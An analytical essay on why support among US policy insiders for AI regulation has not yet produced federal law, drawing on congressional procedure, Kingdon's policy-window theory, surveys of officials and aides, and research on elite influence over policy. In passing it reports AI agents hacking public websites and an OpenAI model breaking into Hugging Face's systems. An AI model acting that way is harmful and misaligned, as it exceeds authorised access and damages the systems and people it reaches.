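# Why policy insiders' support for AI regulation does or does not become law

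## Who policy insiders are and how opinion can become law

Governments regulate artificial intelligence through statutes, regulations that agencies write under those statutes, and executive orders. In the United States, only Congress can pass a federal statute, and by December 2026 it had passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many people who work on policy nevertheless say AI needs binding rules. A binding rule is a statute or regulation that an authority can enforce, unlike a guideline, a company's pledge or a voluntary framework. Political scientists have studied for decades why such opinion sometimes becomes law and often does not, and they still disagree about whose opinion matters.

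By September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had all called for greater government oversight of AI, and lawmakers in both parties agreed that the country needed more guardrails, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report. Yet even narrow attempts at regulation had failed. President Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group that Chuck Schumer had formed as majority leader recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of that either. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked reporters "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing other things Congress had failed to finish.

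Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills as of early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had passed.

### Four groups with different powers

A policy insider is someone who makes or advises on public policy for a living, such as a legislator, a legislative aide, an official or a think-tank expert. Academic definitions are often broader. Society Today's *Egocentrism in politics* quotes the political scientists Furnas and LaPira, who define "unelected political elites" as public servants with authoritative roles and outsiders who routinely deal with people in government as part of their jobs. This definition includes judges, lobbyists, scientists, military officers and business leaders, but not members of Congress. The term "elite opinion" is looser still, because many studies identify the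 elite by income, and their respondents may never have met a legislator.

Data for Progress' *Political Elites Are More Supportive of Progressive Policies Than the Average Voter* (2021) used nearly the same definition as Furnas and LaPira. It asked more than 3,500 people about ten policy proposals and found that they favoured a wide range of progressive policies more than the average likely voter did. But the definition is so broad that the total counts a pundit and a senior civil servant equally, and neither can vote on a bill. Elected members, their staff, outside experts and industry leaders therefore need separate treatment.

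Only elected members can introduce a bill and vote on it, and their power is very unequal. A count of members who favour regulation therefore means little unless one also knows which members they are. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains that party leaders in each chamber typically plan and coordinate what happens to bills. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), the members with most control over the timetable were among the least committed to a vote. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, did not know whether the AI bill he was preparing would win support, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was still asking whether the two parties could agree.

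Staff do much of the reading, drafting and negotiating. A House office may employ up to 18 full-time people, and the most senior, usually the chief of staff or the legislative director, turns the incoming information into a recommendation on how to vote. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) cites earlier evidence that aides have their own influence, since members who exchange more senior staff with one another behave more alike than their other characteristics would predict. In the paper's own survey, from August 2016, 101 senior aides were asked what their constituents wanted on five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage. Compared with opinion polling, the aides misjudged their constituents on all five, often by thinking them more conservative than they were. Aides who disagreed with their constituents were less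 accurate, as were those who had more contact with business and conservative groups. Fewer than one in ten of the invited aides replied, and no question concerned AI, but the results suggest that congressional aides can mistake their own opinions, or those of lobbyists, for the opinions of voters.

Outside experts can't vote on bills, but they testify, publish and help write proposals. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide, he found that academics, researchers and consultants affect the alternatives under discussion more than the agenda, and the long-term direction of policy more than its short-term results. This suggests that experts have more influence over what a bill contains than over when lawmakers take it up.

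Industry leaders have no vote either, but they have money for lobbying and elections and know things about their products that legislators do not. Kingdon found that interest groups more often block change than promote it. If the same holds for AI, a chief executive's call for regulation should have less effect than that executive's objection to a particular clause. Khanal and colleagues, whose work Signé (2026) reviews in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, see a more active role for the large technology companies. They call these companies "super policy entrepreneurs", which can move some problems up the agenda and others down, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for the lobbying and research around the decision.

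Executive-branch officials are also policy insiders, and they can act without waiting for Congress. However, their actions are easier to undo than a statute. For example, Donald Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight soon after returning to office. The president can also veto a bill, which then becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override the veto.

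### Five steps from a view to an enforced rule

Opinion becomes a binding rule in five steps, and support can be lost at each one. People hold a view, the issue reaches the agenda, enough of them agree on a text, the legislature enacts it, and an agency enforces the law.

People can support AI regulation without working to pass it, and those who agree that it is needed may disagree about what form it should take. In September 2026 Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, told Roll Call that regulation should start with the industry, and that Congress could codify some of the results. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing. Both senators could truthfully tell a pollster that AI needs guardrails, though only Cantwell was asking for binding rules from the outset.

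The agenda is the set of subjects to which officials are giving serious attention at a given time. It depends heavily on salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. Salience is distinct from which side people take, so a voter may favour strict AI rules and still choose a candidate on the price of food. Legislators also give some issues more attention than others. On 15 September, amid the industry's warnings, Republican senators held a policy lunch at which, several of them said, AI regulation did not come up in any depth. The kind of public attention matters as well as the amount. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff, who found that public discussion of AI on social media leads congressional attention to the subject, but only when the public is discussing AI's economic side. Discussion of its ethics had no such effect.

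Drafting a bill requires choices that a general opinion leaves open, such as which companies to cover, who runs the tests, and whether the federal law overrides, or preempts, state laws on the same subject. A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. That clause made the bill unpopular with some AI-safety advocates and certain Democrats, even though they wanted a law. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte had not formally joined it when Hashim and colleagues wrote in December.

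The rules of Congress matter most at enactment. A federal bill faces many veto points, or stages at which a person or body can stop it: committees, the leaders who control each chamber's floor, the votes themselves, and the president. The House considers most bills under suspension of the rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, this procedure allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires the support of two-thirds of the members voting. Most other bills need a special rule from the House Rules Committee, which is in effect an arm of the majority party's leadership. A bill that 60% of the House supports therefore fails under suspension, and it gets a simple-majority vote only if the leaders want one or a majority of members sign a petition to force it. Solender (2026) points out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that most legislation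 needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer of 2026 and none had reached the House floor.

Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one veto point. This creates status quo bias, the tendency of a political system to leave policy unchanged even when most people favour a change. The bias hinders bad proposals as well as good ones, which is why some people defend it.

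Enforcement comes last, and it needs an agency with staff, money and legal powers. Researchers have documented many policies that governments adopted but that did not produce the intended results. Delay can cause this. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues judged the strongest of December's three bills, would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, Congress could have amended or postponed them, and AI models would have advanced.

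As an invented example, suppose a proposal that most insiders favour has a 50% chance of surviving each of the four steps after they form a view. If the steps were independent, it would become an enforced rule one time in sixteen. Nobody knows the real odds, and the steps are not independent, since a proposal popular enough to survive one is more likely to survive the next. Still, very few proposals may become law even when insiders widely support them.

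### Kingdon's policy windows

The five steps leave out timing. Kingdon's book is the standard account of why an issue can stall for years and then advance within weeks. He built on a 1972 paper by Cohen, March and Olsen, who compared decision-making in organisations to a garbage can in which problems, solutions and people looking for something to decide mix and combine unpredictably. Kingdon grouped these elements into three streams.

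In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve, perhaps after an accident or because an existing programme is going badly. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and test whether they are technically feasible. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of office, interest-group campaigns and shifts in the public mood. Each stream runs largely on its own, so experts may refine a proposal for a decade while nobody in power is looking for one.

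A policy window is a short period in which attention, a ready proposal and political conditions coincide, so that a law can pass. A sudden, visible disaster or scandal, known as a focusing event, may open one, and so may a change of government. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then try to attach the proposal they already favour to the problem now getting attention. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, described the role of focusing events more bluntly in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

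On this reading, there was a problem and there were several proposals in September 2026, but the politics were hostile. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly voiced fears about their own products, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, in a letter that Solender obtained, cited swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites. Bipartisan bills were available, but the president was calling the danger a hoax, and the Speaker had signalled that the House would not act before a recess that would last until after the November elections. Those elections changed the politics, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. However, Trump keeps the veto, and Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* had cautioned in June that Democrats were divided over how aggressively to regulate.

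There was also no agreement on what the problem was. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe Kingdon's framework as one for policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Frontier AI fits that description well. Some in Washington fear that regulation will slow American companies and let China win the race, while others fear the unregulated models.

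Signé reviews several gaps that later scholars have found in the framework. Birkland showed in 1998 that whether a focusing event opens a window depends largely on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. A more serious limitation is that Kingdon mainly explained how issues reach the agenda, and many issues get no further. Herweg and colleagues therefore split the window in two in 2015. In the agenda window, a problem is matched with a proposal. Supporters must then get the proposal adopted in a later decision window, where party numbers and veto powers matter. Øvald argued in 2024 that the agenda window yields only a commitment to act, and that different people, skilled in bargaining and coalition-building, have to turn it into policy. The September statements about guardrails look very much like such commitments.

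Critics also object that Kingdon's framework can explain any outcome after the fact. If a law passes, an observer can always say that a window was open, and if it fails, that one stream was missing. Cairney and Zahariadis tried to fix this in 2016 with measurable indicators for each stream, such as sudden changes in social statistics, acceptable cost and the extent of organised opposition. Even so, the framework is better at showing where proposals fail than at predicting whether they will pass, because it does not specify whose wishes make the politics favourable.

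### Four explanations

Researchers and practitioners give four main answers to that question, and they lead to different expectations about AI. The first is that legislators adopt what influential and knowledgeable people agree on. On this view, a federal AI law should follow once insiders converge on a text, even if most voters are thinking about other issues. The second is that legislators act when they fear losing their seats over an issue, so Congress should leave AI alone while voters pay it little attention and move quickly after candidates start to lose elections over it. The third is that a law passes when the affected companies accept it or cannot unite against it, so Congress should enact only those AI rules that the main developers and their investors can tolerate. The fourth is that the number of veto points stalls legislation even when many members agree, so federal AI bills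 should fail despite majority support, while governments with fewer veto points legislate first.

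## What policy insiders say about regulating AI

These explanations all concern what happens to insiders' support for AI rules once it exists. Surveys suggest that this support is broad, but it is much harder to tell how much of it would remain when an actual bill came to a vote.

The most detailed recent survey covers national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, questioned 111 practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a senior group that included former under secretaries and retired generals. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government. Of these, 47% had served in the Defense Department and 36% in the State Department, but only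 17% in Congress or its support agencies. The survey therefore better reflects the views of people who carry out national security policy than of those who write statutes.

Its best-known figure is that 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. This figure comes from comparing answers to two questions. One asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. The other asked what level of catastrophic risk society should tolerate in exchange for leading in AI, given the economic and strategic gains. The answers were ranges, such as 1% to under 5%, and only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. About 25 of them put the likelihood in a higher range than their own limit and 9 put it in the same range, which together make up the 61%. The other 22 put it lower.

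Those 34 people are fewer than a third of everyone surveyed, although the foreword calls them a majority of respondents. Many others set no limit, and 24% said they were too uncertain to name one. Nine of the 34 put the risk and their limit in the same range, so they may think the risk is slightly below their limit. Even if the 56 had been a random sample of practitioners, the margin of error would have been about 13 percentage points, so the true share could be just under half. Still, in a group this small, it is serious that 25 experienced officials and experts judged a risk of mass death to be clearly higher than society should tolerate.

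In the foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that they believe the national security community has largely reached the right conclusion about AI, but that this hasn't been enough to move the institutions that need to act. The executive summary refers to "a broad mandate for guardrails" and to low confidence that institutions can deliver them. "Mandate" is a strong word, because respondents agreed much less about which guardrails they wanted.

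### Agreement shrinks as the questions get specific

The institute asked which "red lines", or absolute limits on the use of AI, respondents would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. Nearly all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fewer supported barring AI from starting military actions that could trigger escalation between states (70%), banning lethal autonomy without human authorisation (56%), or setting a limit on mass surveillance (52%).

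The most popular limit would also require the least change, since US policy already keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also keep AI out of nuclear targeting. The institute published its results in September, so they can't have influenced the committee.

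Regulation came up most directly in an optional section on cybersecurity, which 42 people answered. Asked for the most effective approach to AI's cyber risks, 93% chose some form of standard, but no version had a majority. Fifteen preferred federal minimum rules combined with rules for each sector, 13 preferred sector rules alone, and 11 preferred mandatory federal requirements across all sectors. A coalition might still be possible, because a compromise bill only has to be acceptable to its supporters. Someone who prefers the combined approach, for example, might accept mandatory federal requirements. Respondents gave only their first choice, so the results don't show which other options they would accept.

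The whole group also divided over how to balance the speed of AI development against safety: 38% chose a "balanced" approach, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly prioritised it, and 29% leaned towards speed or strongly prioritised it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this a slight tilt towards caution, but only about three more people favoured safety than speed. Many of those who chose balance may still favour binding rules, so the split mainly shows that insiders disagree about how much progress they would give up for safety.

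Confidence in testing looks stronger, though the report gives two figures for it. The policy section's summary says 79% have confidence in testing and evaluation, while the detailed finding says 74% rate it four or five out of five for effectiveness against catastrophic risk. Both figures appear to come from the same question. Technical safeguards show a similar difference, at 74% and 69%. The higher figures may leave out the 6% or 7% of people who were unsure, but the report does not explain the difference. Either way, the question was whether testing works, so a respondent could rate it five out of five and still oppose a law that requires it.

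Polls of congressional aides raise the same difficulty and come with less information about their methods. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a report on a Christian website for congressional staff, says 86% of aides in Capitol Pulse, a poll run by an organisation called CNCT, wanted government to be the first stop for regulating AI. That figure is an average of 77% among aides to Republicans and 96% among aides to Democrats. The rest of each group chose the reported alternative, "private industry". Respondents were therefore choosing who should regulate, and an aide who wanted only a light federal law could have picked government.

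The results by age do not fit the overall figure of 86% either. Support was 88% among aides over 30 and 94% among younger ones, so the overall figure could be lower than both only if many respondents belonged to neither group.

In another of HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports, 57% of aides backed a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. Another 37% wanted federal regulation alone, 3% preferred state regulation alone, and 3% preferred presidential executive orders. In February, the Institute for Family Studies presented the result as support for decentralised oversight in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). Counting both the aides who wanted a combination and those who wanted federal regulation alone, 94% wanted some federal regulation.

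Few people would object to a "reasonable" combination, and the phrase leaves open which state laws would survive, a question that has divided supporters of the Obernolte and Trahan bill. HillFaith published no sample size, field dates or full question wording for either poll, so readers can't tell whether these percentages describe 50 of the about 12,000 congressional aides or 1,000.

A much larger survey, by the consultancy Penta Group, questioned 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and what Penta calls key opinion formers between 3 February and 20 April 2026. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that 51% put AI among the three areas "in the greatest need of additional federal regulation". Cryptocurrencies came next with 34%, ahead of healthcare costs with 27%. This is good evidence that AI regulation is salient to insiders, but weaker evidence of what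 they want, because someone who dislikes most regulation could still choose AI.

### The parties have moved apart

An older survey of local government officials has the best sampling in this field. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used random samples of elected county, municipal and township officials, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. Agreement that "AI should be regulated by the government" rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Each wave used a separate sample, so the results show a change in the group but not which officials changed their minds. Other events that year may also have contributed to the rise.

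Local officials' support also depended on the policy. Across both survey waves, 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules and 72% wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Only 52% backed bias audits for AI used in hiring, and more officials opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition. Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar benefits and harms from AI, but Democrats consistently supported regulation more, although Republican support was growing quickly.

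Congress once seemed to be heading the same way. In 2024 the House leaders of both parties appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. The task force made 85 recommendations, and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that all 24 members had co-sponsored them.

By mid-2026, NOTUS found far less common ground. Its journalist Anusha Mathur collected public statements and bills from 256 members of Congress and classified each member as positive, critical or mixed towards AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical, while fewer than 15% of each party held the view more common in the other party. Penta found a similar divide when it scored 161 candidates in the 2 June primaries on a scale from -100 (shut AI down) to +100 (unleash it). Democrats averaged -31 and Republicans +34.

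Mathur calls the sorting inherently subjective, and it leaves out more than half of Congress. No matching count exists from 2023 or 2024, so the evidence of change comes mainly from members' memories. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that much of the earlier bipartisanship "ground to a halt". Members can also be positive about AI and still want some rules for it. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation, though most preferred a light touch.

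### Few insiders expect a law

Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, regularly polls senior congressional aides with LSG, a public affairs firm. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 11% of aides thought the current Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework, while 43% expected protections for children online to pass and 48% expected a farm bill. The fieldwork ran from 6 to 24 April, according to Punchbowl News' *Democratic Hill aides*, and overlapped with the end of Penta's survey, in which AI topped the list of areas needing federal regulation.

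The gap also appeared earlier, in an edition of Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* from about spring 2024. In that survey, 63% of aides said the member they worked for thought it important for that Congress to prioritise legislation on AI risks, but only 13% of aides thought AI regulation was likely to pass that year. The 63% figure depends on aides' reports of their bosses' opinions, which may be wrong. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that aides misjudge their constituents' opinions, though aides presumably know their bosses' views better than those of voters.

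Aides' expectations also split by party differently than their preferences do. In Capitol Pulse, Democratic aides favored government regulation more than Republican aides did, yet in April 2026 only 5% of them expected an AI framework to pass, compared with 18% of Republicans. In 2024, when Democrats held the Senate and the White House, Democratic aides were slightly more likely than Republicans to expect one, at 16% to 11%. Aides seem to be judging who controls Congress and what that party would pass. A "federal AI framework" written by Republicans might consist largely of preempting state laws, which many Democrats would not count as a success.

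On a separate question in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), 70% of 85 senior aides thought even preemption, in which Congress would override state AI rules, was unlikely in 2026. While 25% thought it likely, only 4% called it very likely.

Outside experts are pessimistic about the longer term. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts what they expected of AI and its governance by 2035. Brandt and Segal reported in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026) that more than 80% expected fragmented governance. Only 5% expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep pace with AI. More than 70% called a serious accident the most likely trigger for change, but this is a forecast, not evidence that accidents produce laws. In this summary, Brandt and Segal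 do not explain how the council chose the experts.

These answers don't show what the experts want, since a person can expect fragmented governance and dread it. The experts named regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry, among their main concerns. Some of the national security respondents also worried that officials without technical expertise depend on what AI companies tell them. People with this worry may want regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill because they think the companies wrote it.

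### Why the support may be shallower than it looks

An insider can want AI regulation without supporting a particular bill, support a bill until its drawbacks become clear, or accept the drawbacks but expect the bill to fail. The surveys measure general support for regulation well, and Punchbowl's polls measure expectations. None of the published results gives the share of insiders who support a named AI bill, and hardly any show whether insiders would still support regulation given specific drawbacks. For example, a question could test whether respondents would still support mandatory testing if it delayed American models by three months while Chinese developers carried on.

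Support tends to weaken when a policy involves a clear trade-off. When the national security respondents had to choose between safety and speed, safety did not get a majority. Among the local officials, 76% supported retraining workers at risk from automation, but 58% opposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that would address the same problem at far greater expense.

Respondents also risk nothing by giving an anonymous pollster a general answer. Most local officials (57%) thought their own government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI within a few years, and more than half felt too poorly informed to make them. Lack of familiarity is probably a smaller problem among federal insiders today. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reported that six in ten in Penta's survey used AI at least once a day, and 27% said it informed their perspective on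 a topic, up from 17% in 2025. But using AI does not commit them to a position on how to regulate the companies that make it.

Public positions carry more political risk, and some offices backed away from theirs. When Mathur asked members whether NOTUS had classified them correctly, Democratic communications staff sent anxious messages objecting that "critical" was too simple. A dozen Democrats moved out of the critical category as a result. One was Representative Dave Min of California, who had warned at a roundtable that AI's challenges could lead to "a revolution". In his reply to NOTUS, Min praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before turning to safety and jobs. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive about AI. If members hesitate over a label in a news article, their support for a contested bill is probably not secure.

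Anonymity could equally hide deeper support than is apparent. An aide may privately favour rules that party leaders oppose. In Capitol Pulse, 77% of Republican aides chose government over private industry, although Speaker Johnson has said the companies could regulate themselves. Some of those aides might welcome a bill if the leadership allowed a vote. The poll can't distinguish them from colleagues who think only that any regulating is the government's job.

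### Who answers, and who pays

Most insiders don't answer surveys. For the Congressional Capacity Survey of 2017, researchers sent questionnaires to 8,485 congressional staff and received 441 replies, about 5%, according to LegBranch, a website about Congress. The stated margin of error was 4.5 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, and the 95% who didn't reply may think differently. Punchbowl's aides sign themselves up, and even if Punchbowl had picked its 85 aides at random, the margin of error would be about 11 points.

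The Institute for Security and Technology invited 350 people through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed questionnaire. Shanahan and Reiner write that they chose the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction. More respondents reduce random error but don't correct for bias in who agrees to take part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more candid, acknowledging that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. Sixteen people answered in an interview, which may have encouraged more respectable answers.

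Sponsors have interests as well. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A survey showing that officials are alarmed would help that campaign. However, the authors say that supporters did not determine the conclusions, and a campaigner would probably not have wanted to report that only 12% of respondents strongly prioritised safety. Penta's motive is commercial. It presents its research to companies that are following policy in Washington, and they may give it more attention if regulation looks likely.

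A bigger distortion may come when people retell the results. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that at the survey's launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But their median estimate was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Anyone who heard only the launch would have thought the respondents agreed much more than they did.

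Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than its headline percentages. If the national security sample leans towards people who worry about AI, officials in general are probably less cautious than its near-even split between safety and speed suggests. Asking random samples the same questions repeatedly can show how opinion changes, as it did for local officials. Concern among insiders may also have risen since they were surveyed. The national security survey closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Penta's and Punchbowl's fieldwork had ended months earlier.

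Aides' forecasts have held up well so far. Congress passed no general AI law in 2024, and by early December 2026, with a month left in its term, the current Congress had neither passed a federal AI framework nor preempted state rules. But most bills in Congress fail, so a forecast that any given bill will not pass is usually right.

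## The case that elite and expert opinion shapes policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), a well-known study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, found that elite opinion influences US policy far more than public opinion does. It examined 1,779 proposed policy changes, each taken from a national poll between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed it. Gilens and a team of researchers checked whether the government had adopted each change within four years of the poll. It had adopted 588 of them, or 33%.

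"Elite" in this study means well-off. Gilens used the polls' income questions to estimate support among people at the 50th income percentile, who stood for average citizens, and at the 90th, who stood for economic elites. For organised interests, Gilens and Page recorded the positions of 43 groups, most of them from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies. They combined these positions into an index that rises as more groups favour a change and falls as more oppose it, with strong positions counting double.

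### What Gilens and Page found

Rich people, middle-income people and lobby groups often want the same things, so comparing each group's wishes with policy outcomes can't show whose wishes matter. Gilens and Page therefore used a regression, which estimates how much the chance of adoption rises with one group's support when the other groups' positions stay the same. They expressed support as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share in favour. On this scale, a rise from 80% to 90% counts about twice as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.

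When Gilens and Page tested each group separately, all three appeared to matter, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for economic elites and 0.59 for interest groups. When Gilens and Page put all three into one equation, the coefficients for elites and interest groups barely changed, at 0.76 and 0.56, but the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence and get what they want mainly when richer people want it too.

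With a coefficient of 0.76, the model predicts that the government adopts a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent Americans favour it, and about 45% of the time when four in five do. Strong elite support therefore more than doubles a proposal's chances, but most proposals that have it still fail.

That last point depends a little on how one counts. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) re-examined the raw data and found that the government adopted 52% of the changes that at least 80% of the affluent favoured. The raw figure is probably higher because it includes proposals with almost unanimous support, and because other groups often backed the same proposals. For changes that at least 80% of middle-income people favoured, the figure was 47%. On either count, a proposal that the affluent overwhelmingly support has roughly an even chance of being adopted,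 at best.

The full equation also explains only 7.4% of the variation in outcomes, so knowing what all three groups want is a poor guide to what the government will do. Bashir points out that 23% of changes went through even when neither the affluent nor the middle favoured them. The 7.4% figure does not disprove a link between elite opinion and policy, because low figures are common when an outcome can only be yes or no.

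### How often the rich win

*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) used the same data and found that majorities of the rich and the middle class wanted the same outcome on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle class 87 times (47%), a gap that chance could easily produce.

These totals count a blocked proposal as a win for whichever group opposed it. Getting a change adopted is harder, and the rich did better at it. The government adopted 37% of the changes that the rich favoured and the middle opposed, against 26% of those that the middle favoured and the rich opposed. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance because there are so few cases. Branham and colleagues also grouped all 1,779 proposals by which income groups had a majority in favour, using people at the 10th income percentile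 to represent the poor.

| Majority in favour among | Proposals | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| No group | 546 | 24% |
| The poor only | 70 | 19% |
| The middle only | 24 | 38% |
| The rich only | 91 | 38% |
| The poor and the middle | 54 | 20% |
| The poor and the rich | 16 | 31% |
| The middle and the rich | 97 | 34% |
| All three | 881 | 40% |

Branham and colleagues conclude that inequalities in representation are limited, but some of these rows fit Gilens and Page's account rather well. Changes that only the rich wanted passed nearly as often as changes that everyone wanted. Changes that the poor and the middle wanted but the rich opposed passed no more often than changes that nobody wanted. The bottom row matters most for AI regulation, because it shows that even changes favoured by majorities of the poor, the middle and the rich failed 60% of the time.

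Gilens's main answer to this kind of counting is that people can get the policies they want without having influence, because those with influence may want the same policies. He made this distinction in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), a reply to the political scientist Peter Enns, who had argued that middle-income Americans don't rebel because policy usually matches their preferences. Gilens added that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns objected in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison rested on 5.1% of the data.

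### Whether the method can separate rich from middle

Across the 1,779 proposals, the correlation between the preferences of the rich and the middle is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gilens and Page argued that part of this comes from errors that affect both groups' answers in the same poll, and correcting for them lowered the correlation to 0.78. Bashir doubted that a regression could separate the two groups even at 0.78, and tested this by simulating data in which average citizens had real influence, with a true coefficient of 0.41. In more than a fifth of the simulations, Gilens and Page's method wrongly estimated average citizens' influence as near zero.

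Gilens reran the code and found that the problem was in the simulation. Bashir had converted a continuous outcome to yes-or-no, which reduced the true coefficient from 0.41 to 0.30, and had then discarded about 95% of the simulated datasets. The average estimate in the remaining 5% was only 0.11. Without those two steps, the method made the error less than 1% of the time. This convincingly rebuts the simulation but does not address Bashir's counts from the real data. Gilens and Page also rejected the other main criticisms in a 2016 article on Good Authority, a political science website.

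The newest and most thorough challenge concerns a method Gilens used before the 2014 article. He kept only the proposals on which support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. Among those 723 proposals, adoption rose with support among the rich but not with support among the poor. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) argues that selecting proposals this way created the result.

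Proposals that the rich like more than the poor do are more likely to pass, for whatever reason, and tend to have low support among the poor because of how Gilens selected them. Proposals that the poor like more are less likely to pass and tend to have high support among the poor. Within each set, proposals with more support among the poor pass more often. But when Gilens combined the two sets, the difference in how often they pass cancelled out this pattern and the poor appeared to have no influence, an example of Simpson's paradox.

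Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had equal influence, with a coefficient of 0.164 each. Gilens's method still gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 Gilens had found in the real data. After Enns corrected for the paradox, the real data gave 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

This does not prove that rich and poor have equal influence. In further simulations where policy followed only the rich, the corrected method still indicated that the poor had influence. Enns concludes that the two groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show whose wishes policy follows. A related weakness of the 2014 regression is that its results depend heavily on the correction for shared polling error, an error that Enns thinks Gilens and Page overestimated. When Enns treated the public as a single group, its opinion predicted policy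 at least as well as the positions of business lobbies did.

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated ..."?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns how much this changes the political conclusion, since proposals that the affluent prefer do pass more often. Enns replied that the higher pass rate may not benefit the affluent. Some of those proposals were unpopular with both rich and poor, such as a cut to Medicare that 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported. Lobbies, billionaires or politicians may have wanted such proposals for their own reasons.

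Party may also account for some of the apparent influence of money. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, studied 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and found that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent. When a senator's party supporters and affluent constituents wanted different things, the senator usually voted with the party supporters.

All of these studies are correlational, so they can't rule out that something else shaped both affluent people's views and government policy. The claim that average citizens have no influence now looks doubtful. It is safer to say that proposals are more likely to be adopted when affluent people support them, and that a large share of widely supported proposals fail in both sides' figures.

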